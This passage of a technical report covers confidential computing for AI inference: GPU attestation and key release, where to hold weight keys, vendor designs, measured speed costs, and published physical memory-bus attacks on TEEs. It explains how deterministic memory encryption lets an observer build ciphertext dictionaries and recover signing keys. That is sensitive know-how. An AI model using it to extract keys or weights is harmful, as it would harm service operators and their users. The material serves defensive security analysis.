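| GPU memory | Plain, with access blocked | Plain, with access blocked (inferred from the release notes) | Encrypted, with access blocked | Access blocked; NVIDIA has not specified whether it is encrypted |
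| GPU-to-GPU links | Plain | Encrypted | Not available in confidential mode | Inside the protected domain |

Encrypting the GPU's memory makes little difference against a malicious hypervisor, which faces the same firewall whether or not the memory is encrypted. If the firewall had a flaw, encryption would probably not help, because the GPU decrypts data whenever it reads its own memory. Encryption helps against someone who can tap the memory's wiring.

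NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, and researchers have broken processor TEEs by tapping the memory bus. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's conflicting claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

### One request, from startup to reply

The steps below use the earlier example of a hospital that sends patient records to a model that a developer owns and a cloud provider hosts. They combine NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA's version uses Kubernetes, a common system for assigning containers to servers, and runs each group of containers in its own confidential virtual machine.

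1. **Preparation.** The developer builds and signs the program that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy for releasing the key. The provider and its software supplier register the measurements that correct hardware and software should produce. The developer has to trust the computers that built the program. It should also check the registered values itself, or a dishonest provider could approve its own altered software.
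2. **Startup.** Kubernetes chooses a server, and the host starts the virtual machine. Neither has to be honest, because altered software will change the measurements. The host can still refuse to start anything.
3. **Measurement.** The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents, and the software inside measures what it loads next. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings. Everyone has to trust the chip makers, here Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU.
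4. **Evidence.** A program in the virtual machine obtains a fresh random number from the verifier and collects signed reports from both chips. On an Intel host, an Intel module writes the processor's report and a separate protected program signs it. The GPU signs with a key that it derives at startup, and its identity key vouches for that key, as in Caliptra. The makers must have kept their certificate keys safe.
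5. **Policy check.** The verifier checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the GPU's certificates. It then compares the measurements with the expected values. Outdated evidence, unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature leads to rejection. The developer has to trust whoever runs the verifier, which may pass the GPU's report to an online service run by NVIDIA.
6. **Key release.** The virtual machine has created a temporary pair of keys and put the public one in its signed evidence. The key service encrypts the weight key with it, so the host can carry the message but cannot open it. The developer has to trust the key service and everyone who can edit its policy.
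7. **Loading.** The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in private memory, and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted path. The developer relies on the program not to write a plain copy anywhere else.
8. **The prompt.** The hospital's software requests an attestation report, checks it, and encrypts the patient record so that only the attested virtual machine can read it. The hospital has to trust the chip makers and whoever confirmed that the program does not keep prompts.
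9. **The reply.** The GPU calculates the answer, and the virtual machine encrypts it for the hospital. The provider delivers it without being able to read it, but sees its size and timing.

A dishonest host might present a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere while attaching a different device to the virtual machine. The driver prevents this by fetching the report over the encrypted session it already has with the attached GPU. In full confidential mode, the driver also blocks work until the customer or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready.

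A service could leave out the hospital's check and still appear secure in a web browser. The encrypted connection would then end at the provider's own computers, which would decrypt the prompt and pass it to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this can protect the model but not the user's data. The process NVIDIA describes finishes when the service starts accepting ordinary encrypted web traffic, so a hospital would have to confirm separately that its connection ends inside the virtual machine.

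In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, reported by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

### Who controls the key

An attacker who can persuade the key service to release the weight key does not need to break any chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder with a developer's AWS administrator login. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the file. Their paper compares three places to run the key service:

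| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Easiest to set up, and may already recognize attestation reports | The provider, or an intruder with the right login, could get around the policy |
| The developer's own server | Outside the cloud provider's control | The developer has to build it securely, check reports correctly and protect an external connection |
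| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Hard to build, since some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to be inside the TEE. Using a cloud provider's key service still protects a developer from curious staff and other tenants, but not fully from the provider as a company. Protection from the provider is often the reason for choosing confidential computing.

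Developers can limit the damage by logging every use of the key and by keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. Keeping it offline suits a model that runs on a few servers for long periods. A deployment that starts new servers all day would need the key service online most of the time.

### Flaws in approved code

Attestation identifies the code in a TEE, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that code with the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that contains no secrets, so that the developer, the provider and ideally the customer can read its source code.

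The running program might still differ from the published source. A reproducible build lets each party compile the source independently and check that the result is bit-for-bit identical. A reproducible build is difficult to achieve because the final package also includes an operating system, code libraries and other third-party material. Where this fails, experts can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this is slower and less conclusive.

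Even code written in good faith can have bugs, and a malformed prompt might exploit one in the program that reads it, giving the attacker access to the unencrypted weights inside the TEE. Attestation would not reveal a compromised library either, if the developer had approved the version that contained it. The attackers who tampered with PyTorch's supply chain in 2022 could have entered a TEE this way.

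Old versions are as much of a problem here as in secure boot. If a developer fixes a flaw but forgets to remove the old program from the key policy, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version, wait for the key service to release the key, and exploit the flaw.

Kubernetes administrators can normally open a command line inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues warn that doing this in a confidential virtual machine can give an administrator full control inside it. Their system, EnclaveX, measures the individual AI program and releases keys only to that program. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

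NVIDIA handles this with a policy inside the virtual machine that limits the commands the host can send. The verifier checks the policy along with the rest of the software. This should work if the policy is strict, but a developer who approves a loose one to make debugging easier will get a valid attestation report for a machine that administrators can enter. NVIDIA also warns that settings supplied by Kubernetes remain untrusted unless the developer seals them cryptographically, and that a malicious host could substitute its own storage.

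Debugging modes carry a similar risk. NVIDIA's developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on, and a GPU in this mode fails the normal attestation check. Much of the protection would be lost if a key service accepted such a GPU anyway.

### How Apple, Google and Meta do it

Three companies use related designs to process personal data in their own datacenters. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The table describes the designs as the companies and their reviewers presented them around launch.

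| Service | Attestation | What outsiders can inspect | Operator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The device encrypts its request only for servers running software listed in a public log | The software image of every production release, source code for some parts, and a test environment | No remote command line or interactive debugging |
| Google Private AI Compute | The device sets up an encrypted channel to an attested environment | Mainly Google's technical summary and a review by the security company NCC Group | Administrators have no access to the protected workloads |
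| Meta Private Processing | The app compares the server's report with a log kept by a third party | Software images and their digests, with source code promised for some parts | No remote command line |

Apple's public log is the strongest feature in the table. To read a user's request with altered software, Apple would have to list that software where researchers could examine it or defeat its own hardware checks. Google gave outsiders less to test at launch. NCC Group concluded that Google had tightly limited the risk of data being exposed to outsiders or unexpected processing, unless Google as a whole organization decided to expose it.

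All three route requests through relays that hide the user's network address. This helps security as well as privacy, because an operator who cannot tell who sent a request will struggle to steer a particular person's data to a compromised server.

Apple designs the chips, servers and operating system of Private Cloud Compute, so users have to trust Apple for almost everything. But NVIDIA has announced that its GPUs will help expand the service. Meta already combines confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode, which spreads the trust over several companies.

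These services protect users' data from the operator, but the operator generally controls the model too. They offer little evidence about the harder task of hiding one company's weights from another company's datacenter staff.

AWS instead limits operator access through its Nitro System, which gives staff no way to log in to a customer's server or read its memory. AWS includes this commitment in its service terms, and NCC Group has reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such controls are hard for outsiders to verify. The customer relies on the contract and the review, whereas attestation would provide evidence from the specific machine in use.

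### Which accelerators have the feature

According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the GPU's protection cannot operate without the processor's. The driver holds the keys to the encrypted link, so a host that could read the driver's memory could decrypt everything sent to the GPU.

This creates a problem for NVIDIA's Grace processor, which controls the GPUs in the widely used GB200 and GB300 racks. An NVIDIA comparison lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera, its successor in the Rubin racks. However, Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on the GB300 rack, and a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, implies that only the small GB10 lacks it.

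NVIDIA's validated configurations are better evidence than a sales page or a forum reply. Its *Reference Implementations* lists the hardware for version 1.0 of its confidential container design, released in May 2026. The list includes only certain AMD and Intel host processors, with the H100, H200, B200 or RTX PRO 6000. It does not include Grace systems, Rubin systems or the B300. A server with Blackwell GPUs may therefore lack a working confidential mode.

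The list also limits the size of the model. Eight H200 GPUs have about 1.1 terabytes of memory and eight B200s have about 1.4. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier example would fit in neither. Its developer could either store each parameter in half a byte, which shrinks the weights to 1 terabyte but may reduce accuracy, or split the model between servers.

Splitting a model across servers is awkward under confidential computing. In NVIDIA's August 2025 software, confidential mode was incompatible with the direct route between network cards and GPU memory that AI servers normally use to exchange data, so traffic between servers had to pass through the host. NVIDIA's Rubin platform should ease the problem, since one rack has nearly 21 terabytes of GPU memory inside a single protected domain.

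Confidential mode also makes servers harder to share. Every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses several GPUs must take all of them. NVIDIA does not support dividing one GPU among several customers in this mode, so customers with small workloads pay for capacity they may not need. Production use also requires a paid license from NVIDIA. For whole systems, NVIDIA now also offers "Confidential Bare Metal". The model's owner operates and verifies a dedicated system, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

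Accelerators from other companies are harder to assess:

- **Google TPUs.** Private AI Compute runs on TPUs inside Google's own protected environment. That shows that Google can build such a system for its own services. It does not mean that a cloud customer can rent a TPU and check an attestation report from it.
- **Amazon Trainium.** AWS said in April 2024 that it planned to offer an encrypted path from the customer to Trainium2 chips. A plan is weaker evidence than a validated configuration. Without a TEE on the chip itself, customers depend mainly on Nitro to keep AWS staff and other tenants out.
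- **AMD Instinct.** SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD's host processors and does not automatically extend to its accelerators. In NVIDIA's validated servers, the AMD part is the host and the GPUs are NVIDIA's. A buyer of Helios, AMD's rival to the Rubin rack, should ask for evidence that the accelerator can attest itself, encrypt its link to the host and block the host from its memory.

If an accelerator lacks its own TEE, a developer can still attach it to a confidential virtual machine and use other hardware controls to block the host's access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator. The accelerator also needs a way to isolate its memory and disable its debugging tools.

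### Weights outside the protected server

Confidential inference protects the copy of a model that is answering requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the rest of the model's lifecycle, including backups, from their design. Training is the largest gap because it usually runs on many servers at once and saves frequent checkpoints, which are complete copies of the unfinished model.

Their paper suggests two remedies for the most dangerous models. A developer can train on carefully secured ordinary servers, then encrypt the weights and destroy every unencrypted copy. Or it can train inside a TEE, so that even its own employees never have direct access to the weights. Destroying the copies is possible with current equipment, but the developer has to find them all. Training in a TEE would be safer, but limits on traffic between servers make it difficult for a very large model.

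AES-GCM can safely encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes under one key and counter value, so an encrypted copy of a 2-terabyte model must be split into at least 30 pieces, each with its own counter value. Software that reused a counter value would expose part of the weights, as the repeated pattern did in the four-bit example.

A thief may also steal encrypted weights and keep them until they can be decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a later breach of the key service or an advance in codebreaking could make this possible. The message that delivers the weight key is a likely weak point, because it often relies on the public-key methods that governments now want to replace. An attacker who recorded that message and later broke its encryption would get the key to the whole file, and changing the key afterwards would not protect the stolen copy.

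## Measurements: what confidential computing costs in speed

Encrypting everything that passes between the host and the GPU takes time. Operators measure the effect on throughput and time to first token. Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second for all users together, and it determines how many servers the operator has to pay for. Time to first token is how long a user waits for the answer to begin. Both depend on concurrency, the number of requests the server handles at once.

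### Eight Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the best-controlled figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in good results. They ran each test on the same server, with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. They changed nothing else, including the disks.

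The main model tested was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion for each token. Each request had a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer.

| Requests at once | Normal, tokens per second | Confidential, tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 177 | None |
| 8 | 892 | 896 | None |
| 32 | 2,572 | 2,449 | 4.8% |
| 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |

Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so the small gains at low concurrency are noise. At 32 requests, Asad and Grunseid repeated the test five times per mode in two separate sessions and got losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

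They reported time to first token for a different model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, on a single GPU. With confidential computing on, it rose from 355 to 380 milliseconds (7%) at 16 requests and from 1,286 to 1,337 milliseconds (4%) at 64 requests. Throughput fell by about 3% in both cases.

Qwen3-8B, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, did far worse on the same kind of GPU. Its throughput fell by 34% at 16 requests and 39% at 64. At 64 requests, the time to first token also rose by 58%. The serving software, which schedules requests and feeds them to the GPU, accounted for most of the difference.

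### One H100 in Google's cloud

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on a rentable Google Cloud machine with one H100. The researchers work for Anonym, which is owned by Mozilla.

In one test they kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. With 100 requests in progress, Mistral's throughput fell from 1.54 to 1.32 requests per second, or 14%. Qwen's ceiling fell from 1.01 to 0.84, or 17%. Across all loads the loss was between 10% and 17%. (The paper gives 11.5% to 20.2% because it divides the gap by the slower, confidential figure.)

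Confidential mode had an inconsistent effect on time to first token. Mistral's time was 19% shorter in confidential mode at 32 requests, but up to 6% longer at the heaviest loads. Qwen's time at 32 requests rose from 2.9 seconds in normal mode to 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because the confidential server was already full while the normal one still had room. At 40 and 50 requests, with both servers full, the difference was 9.7%.

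A second test sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 per second for Mistral and 5 for Qwen. In confidential mode, time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. Mistral's average wait was already 280 seconds in normal mode because requests arrived faster than the server could finish them. Judging by its token output, it finished only about 1.46 per second, so each request waited 1/1.46 − 1/10 = 0.585 seconds longer than the one before it. In confidential mode the server finished about 1.24 per second, which raised that increment to 0.706 seconds, or 21% more. Nearly all of Mistral's extra delay therefore comes from the lower throughput rather than a separate slowdown.

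### Where the time goes

Confidential computing hardly slows arithmetic inside the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But copying data from the host to the GPU slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential cloud computing.

They traced the slow copying to three changes. Copies that would normally run side by side have to run one at a time. The program has to wait for each copy to finish instead of doing other work. And every copy, however small, takes extra time to set up. Commands also take longer. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch, the host's instruction to start a calculation, took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5.

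Yin and Wang put the setup time for each copy at about 330 microseconds, while Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds for preparing the encryption. The larger figure probably includes the time spent allocating new memory for the copy. With either figure, copying data in many small pieces takes longer than copying it in a few large ones.

Servers that split a model across GPUs also lose speed to NVLink encryption. On four B200s, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer.

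In this example, two jobs on one GPU each start by copying 1.1 gigabytes of saved conversation data back from host memory. One then generates a 5-token answer, such as a category label, and the other generates 2,000 tokens. The example assumes that each token takes 10 milliseconds and needs 10 launches, and that each launch takes an extra 12 microseconds in confidential mode. It uses the copying speeds Yin and Wang measured.

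| | 5-token answer | 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, normal | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Copying, confidential | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Generating tokens | 50 ms | 20,000 ms |
| Extra launch time, confidential | 0.6 ms | 240 ms |
| Total, normal | 70 ms | 20,020 ms |
| Total, confidential | 150.6 ms | 20,340 ms |
| Increase | 115% | 1.6% |

Real workloads follow the same pattern. When Yin and Wang restored about this much saved data for each request, the time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid lengthened MiniMax's answers from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the throughput loss shrank from 14.4% to 1.1%. In their tests, the slowdown came mainly from reading the prompt, when the eight GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data.

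A faster GPU can lose a larger percentage of its speed to confidential computing, because it shortens the arithmetic but not the copying. With the same model and type of software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

### Software that recovers the speed

Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang are designed around fast copies that run in the background. While the GPU works on one token, the program copies the previous one back to the host. In confidential mode, the program waits for that copy, and the GPU soon runs out of work. In the Qwen3-8B test at 64 requests, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%.

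Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program could continue. The time per token on a single GPU dropped from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal mode. They also report that the single-GPU performance loss fell from as much as 39% to under 1%, but the first figure is for the 8-billion-parameter model and the second is for a 72-billion-parameter model, so the time per token is better evidence.

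Another remedy is to record a long series of launches as a "CUDA graph", which the host can replay with one command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that needed about 181 launches for each step of generation. Confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Real programs fall between these two results. The vLLM version they tested split its graph into pieces and still made about 185 launches per step. At that rate, the 2,000-token job above would take 23% longer instead of 1.6% longer.

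Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the slowdown, because fewer GPUs have to exchange encrypted data. On four GPUs, MiniMax lost only 1.5% of its speed to confidential computing and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

Yin and Wang raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second by changing one setting to turn off vLLM's background copying. Normal mode reached 4,522, so the change closed 57% of the gap. They also tested a patch that added a separate waiting thread, which raised throughput at 512 requests from 5,026 to 5,518, against 6,020 in normal mode. The patch closed about half the gap and reached 92% of normal throughput, though they describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap. They lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test.

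Model loading can speed up even more. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4, mainly by copying its pieces through several secure channels in parallel. Faster loading helps operators who start new servers when demand rises.

Confidential computing slows a model most when the model is too big for the GPU's memory and parts of it have to be copied repeatedly from the host. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran a 132-gigabyte model on an 80-gigabyte H100 and lost up to 88.2% of throughput in confidential mode. To reduce this loss, PipeLLM overlaps encryption with computation. Because a model's layers run in a fixed order, it can predict which block the GPU will need next and encrypt it while the GPU is still processing the current one.

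A wrong guess can leave a block encrypted with a later counter value than the GPU expects, so PipeLLM sends tiny dummy messages until the counter catches up. PipeLLM cut the loss to under 19.6%. When the server was swapping conversation data instead of weights, the loss fell from 33.3–52.8% to 5.2–14.2%. The dummy messages reveal to the host that the server is swapping, and Tan and colleagues left open whether an attacker could use this.

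That model would fit on a single B300 today, with no swapping at all.

### NVIDIA's 98% and everyone else's figures

The claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 hardware, using SGLang with the background-copy fix and other patches. Its table lists losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 combinations of concurrency and prompt length, with an average of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98%. NVIDIA says it measured time to first token but gives no results for it.

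Two further studies used older GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) used an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure. Schambach and colleagues tested an H200 with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens.

| Who ran it | Hardware | Conditions | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Patched software, 1,024-token answers | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai | 8 B200s | Patched software, 2,048-token answers | 0–5.4% |
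| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai | 1 B200 | Software as shipped, small model | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang, Phala | B300 | Mostly software as shipped, several models | 1.1–27.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Anonym | 1 H100 | Rented, fixed number of requests in progress | 10–17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, university researchers | 1 H100 | Rented, small model | 4.4–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues, a university and two companies | 1 H200 | Small model, very short jobs | 26–42%, calculated from the time between tokens |

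NVIDIA's figures are believable for the conditions it chose. Asad and Grunseid got similar results with similar patches, and they also published the poor results for unpatched software. Yin and Wang's lowest figure, 1.1%, comes from a lightly loaded server, where the slow copying path was mostly idle.

The two H100 studies are harder to reconcile. One used an AMD host and the other an Intel host, but the serving software may matter more. Yin and Wang found on an H200 that background copying raised normal throughput from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second, while confidential throughput stayed near 3,100. The same server therefore lost 1% or 11% of its throughput, depending on whether normal mode used background copying, so a small percentage loss can simply mean that the software was already slow in normal mode.

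### Training, and what nobody has measured

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, January 2025) estimated that confidential training on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average. NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported this, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software. Asad and Grunseid tested the real feature on eight B200 GPUs. It made a training step 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The increase was 24% when the 41-billion-parameter model used a more compact 8-bit number format.

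Large models train on many servers, often across many racks. None of these studies measured confidential training at that scale, and no public measurement of it appears to exist. There is reason to expect a much larger slowdown, because traffic between confidential servers has to take the slower route through the host. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 normally. A 41-billion-parameter model produces about 82 gigabytes of updates per step at two bytes each. Sending them once would take 27 seconds instead of 2, while a whole step on Asad and Grunseid's single server took less than 16 seconds. Newer hardware may avoid this bottleneck, but that still needs testing.

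Speed tests also don't show whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the security guarantee held, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with secure boot switched off.

### Whether cost is still a reason to avoid it

For a company that answers users' requests on supported GPUs, speed is no longer a good reason to leave confidential mode off. Making up a 3% loss takes about 3% more servers. Attestation adds little delay because a server normally does it once, at startup. Schambach and colleagues measured it at about 1.2 seconds, though their test ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped some checks.

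The company has to check its software first, because at a 39% loss it would need 64% more servers for the same work, which few would accept. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on a single H100 and then testing with real traffic, which is sensible for anyone who cannot patch the serving program. Services that give very short answers or constantly move data in and out of the GPU should expect to lose more speed even with good software. Developers training across many servers still have a fair objection, because nobody has published how much speed they would lose.

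## Laboratory attacks by someone with physical access

Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that anyone who taps the wires between the processor and its memory modules should see only scrambled data. Between December 2024 and October 2025, university researchers published four attacks that got around this protection with equipment costing about $10 to $1,000. The attacks exploited how server processors apply the encryption algorithm, rather than breaking the algorithm itself. These processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result.

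### Why the encryption leaks

Server processors usually encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS or a close relative. The processor divides memory into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each one by this rule:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original data, C is the encrypted version that goes to the memory module, and E is ordinary AES encryption with a secret key. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 where two rows of bits differ and 0 elsewhere. The tweak T is a pattern that the processor calculates from the block's address. It makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses, which hides obvious patterns such as a long run of zeros. But T never changes for a given address, so the encryption is deterministic.

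In a toy version with 4-bit blocks, address A has the tweak 0101 and address B has the tweak 1100. The cipher turns 0110 into 1110, and 1111 into 1010.

| Write | Address | P | P ⊕ T | After E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0011 | 0110 | 1110 | 1011 |
| 2 | A | 1010 | 1111 | 1010 | 1111 |
| 3 | A | 0011 | 0110 | 1110 | 1011 |
| 4 | B | 0011 | 1111 | 1010 | 0110 |

Someone watching address A sees 1011, 1111 and 1011, and can tell that the third write stored the same value as the first. If they also know that the program always begins by storing 0011 there, they learn that 1011 is the encrypted form of 0011 at that address. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary that translates encrypted data without the key.

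A dictionary is practical only when the data can take few values. Sixteen one-byte model parameters fill a 16-byte block and have 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible combinations, so an attacker could not recover a model's weights this way.

Signing keys are much easier to get. To make an elliptic-curve signature, a program typically processes a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table for each group of bits. With groups of five bits, the table has 32 entries. An observer who saw the encrypted form of each entry when the program filled the table can recognize the entries it fetches later, and each match reveals five bits of the secret number.

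That secret number, k, is not the private key, and the program uses it for only one signature. It is enough to find the private key, though, because every signature satisfies this equation:

s × k = h + r × d

Here s and r are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the message, and d is the private key. Both sides of the equation are remainders after division by a large prime. As a small example, suppose the prime is 23, s = 18, r = 9 and h = 4, and the observer has learned that k = 5. Then s × k is 90, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. The only private key below 23 for which 4 + 9d also leaves 21 is 7. A standard formula solves the real equation just as directly.

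### What servers gave up

Intel's SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its tweak included a counter that changed with every write. Suppose the third write in the toy example had used the tweak 1001, and the cipher turns 1010 into 0111. The processor would then have stored 1110 instead of 1011, and the observer could not have seen the repeat.

The PC version also had an integrity check. For each block, the processor stored a short tag calculated from the data, the address and the counter. If someone altered the block or put back an old copy, the tag no longer matched. To stop an attacker from restoring old counter values too, the processor made tags for groups of counters, then for groups of those groups, up to a single value kept inside the chip.

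This takes more time and storage as memory grows. A design might use an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data, with each level of grouping covering eight items from the level below. It would need 8 levels to protect 512 megabytes and 12 to protect 1 terabyte. A single read could require a check at every level, and 1 terabyte of data would need another 256 gigabytes for counters and tags.

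*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks, says performance was also part of the reason. The switch was understandable, since a confidential virtual machine running a large AI model would not fit in 512 megabytes, but it introduced a weakness that anyone with physical access to the memory modules could exploit.

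### Four attacks in eleven months

All four attacks assume that the attacker controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, a situation confidential computing is meant to protect against. The attacker also needs physical access, at least briefly.

Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham disclosed the BadRAM attack in December 2024. Every memory module has a chip that reports the module's capacity when the server starts. The researchers doubled the reported capacity, so that two addresses led to the same physical location. AMD's processor blocked the hypervisor from a confidential virtual machine's normal addresses but not from the duplicates. The hypervisor could therefore copy encrypted data and later put it back, but could not decrypt it.

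This attack defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP with about $10 of equipment. The researchers restored an old measurement, which made the processor issue a genuine report for a virtual machine they had altered. Some memory modules leave the chip that reports their capacity unlocked, so an administrator may be able to change it with software alone. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at startup, as Intel's server TEEs already did.

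Battering RAM, which followed in autumn 2025, got past those checks. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for about $50 and placed it between a DDR4 memory module (the generation before DDR5) and its slot. The interposer behaved normally at startup and created duplicate addresses only once the server was running. On AMD servers, this made the BadRAM attack possible again.

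The result was worse for Intel's SGX. Intel (2025) acknowledges that the researchers gained "arbitrary read/write access" to protected memory and that the method can be used against attestation keys. The results differ because AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, so data moved to another virtual machine stays scrambled, whereas server SGX used one key for every protected program. The attackers could therefore have the processor decrypt a victim's data for their own program.

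WireTap, published at about the same time by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used an interposer that recorded encrypted memory traffic without altering it. The researchers built a dictionary from the traffic on a DDR4 server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor, and they recovered SGX's attestation key with less than $1,000 of equipment.

Phala, a small confidential cloud provider that employs Yin and Wang, responded immediately by barring new SGX machines from its network and moving to Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. It described TDX as built for DDR5 memory and "hardened against physical bus-level attacks".

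On October 28, 2025, much of the team that built WireTap disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5 memory and breaks TDX. According to Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Like WireTap, it observes memory traffic without altering it. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one of a server's many memory channels, so they used their control of the operating system to steer the data they wanted there and to pause the protected program at useful moments.

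| Attack | Demonstrated on | Equipment | Effect on memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Altered: old encrypted data put back | False attestation of a modified virtual machine |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | About $50 | Altered | Free access to SGX memory; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Observed only | SGX attestation key |
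| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Observed only | Intel attestation key; application keys on Intel and AMD |

In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues tapped a server's memory for less than $1,000, using second-hand instruments and simple tools. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment in a controlled laboratory. On RAND's scale, $170,000 is within the budget of an SL3 crime syndicate, while an SL1 amateur can spend at most $1,000.

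The figure covers the interposition equipment but not the server or the months of expert work needed to develop the method. An amateur would still struggle to invent the attack, but the experts have now published their work, which makes the attack much easier for a competent engineer to repeat.

Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest server processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD added it because earlier attacks had exploited repeated ciphertexts using software alone. It does not stop someone with physical access from reading the ciphertexts off the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys this way from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker with such a key could impersonate the service to its users.

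Chuang and colleagues report that TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from Intel's system, but that the AMD keys it extracted belonged to software running inside the virtual machine. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk credits the attack with stealing AMD's attestation keys as well. BadRAM and Battering RAM defeated AMD's attestation by feeding it false measurements, without taking its key.

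The same timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory, so the dictionary calculation above doesn't rule out every way of learning about a model from its memory traffic. A model on an H100 is harder to attack this way because an interposer cannot reach the GPU's memory. An attacker with a stolen attestation key has a much easier option.

### How a forged report gets the weights

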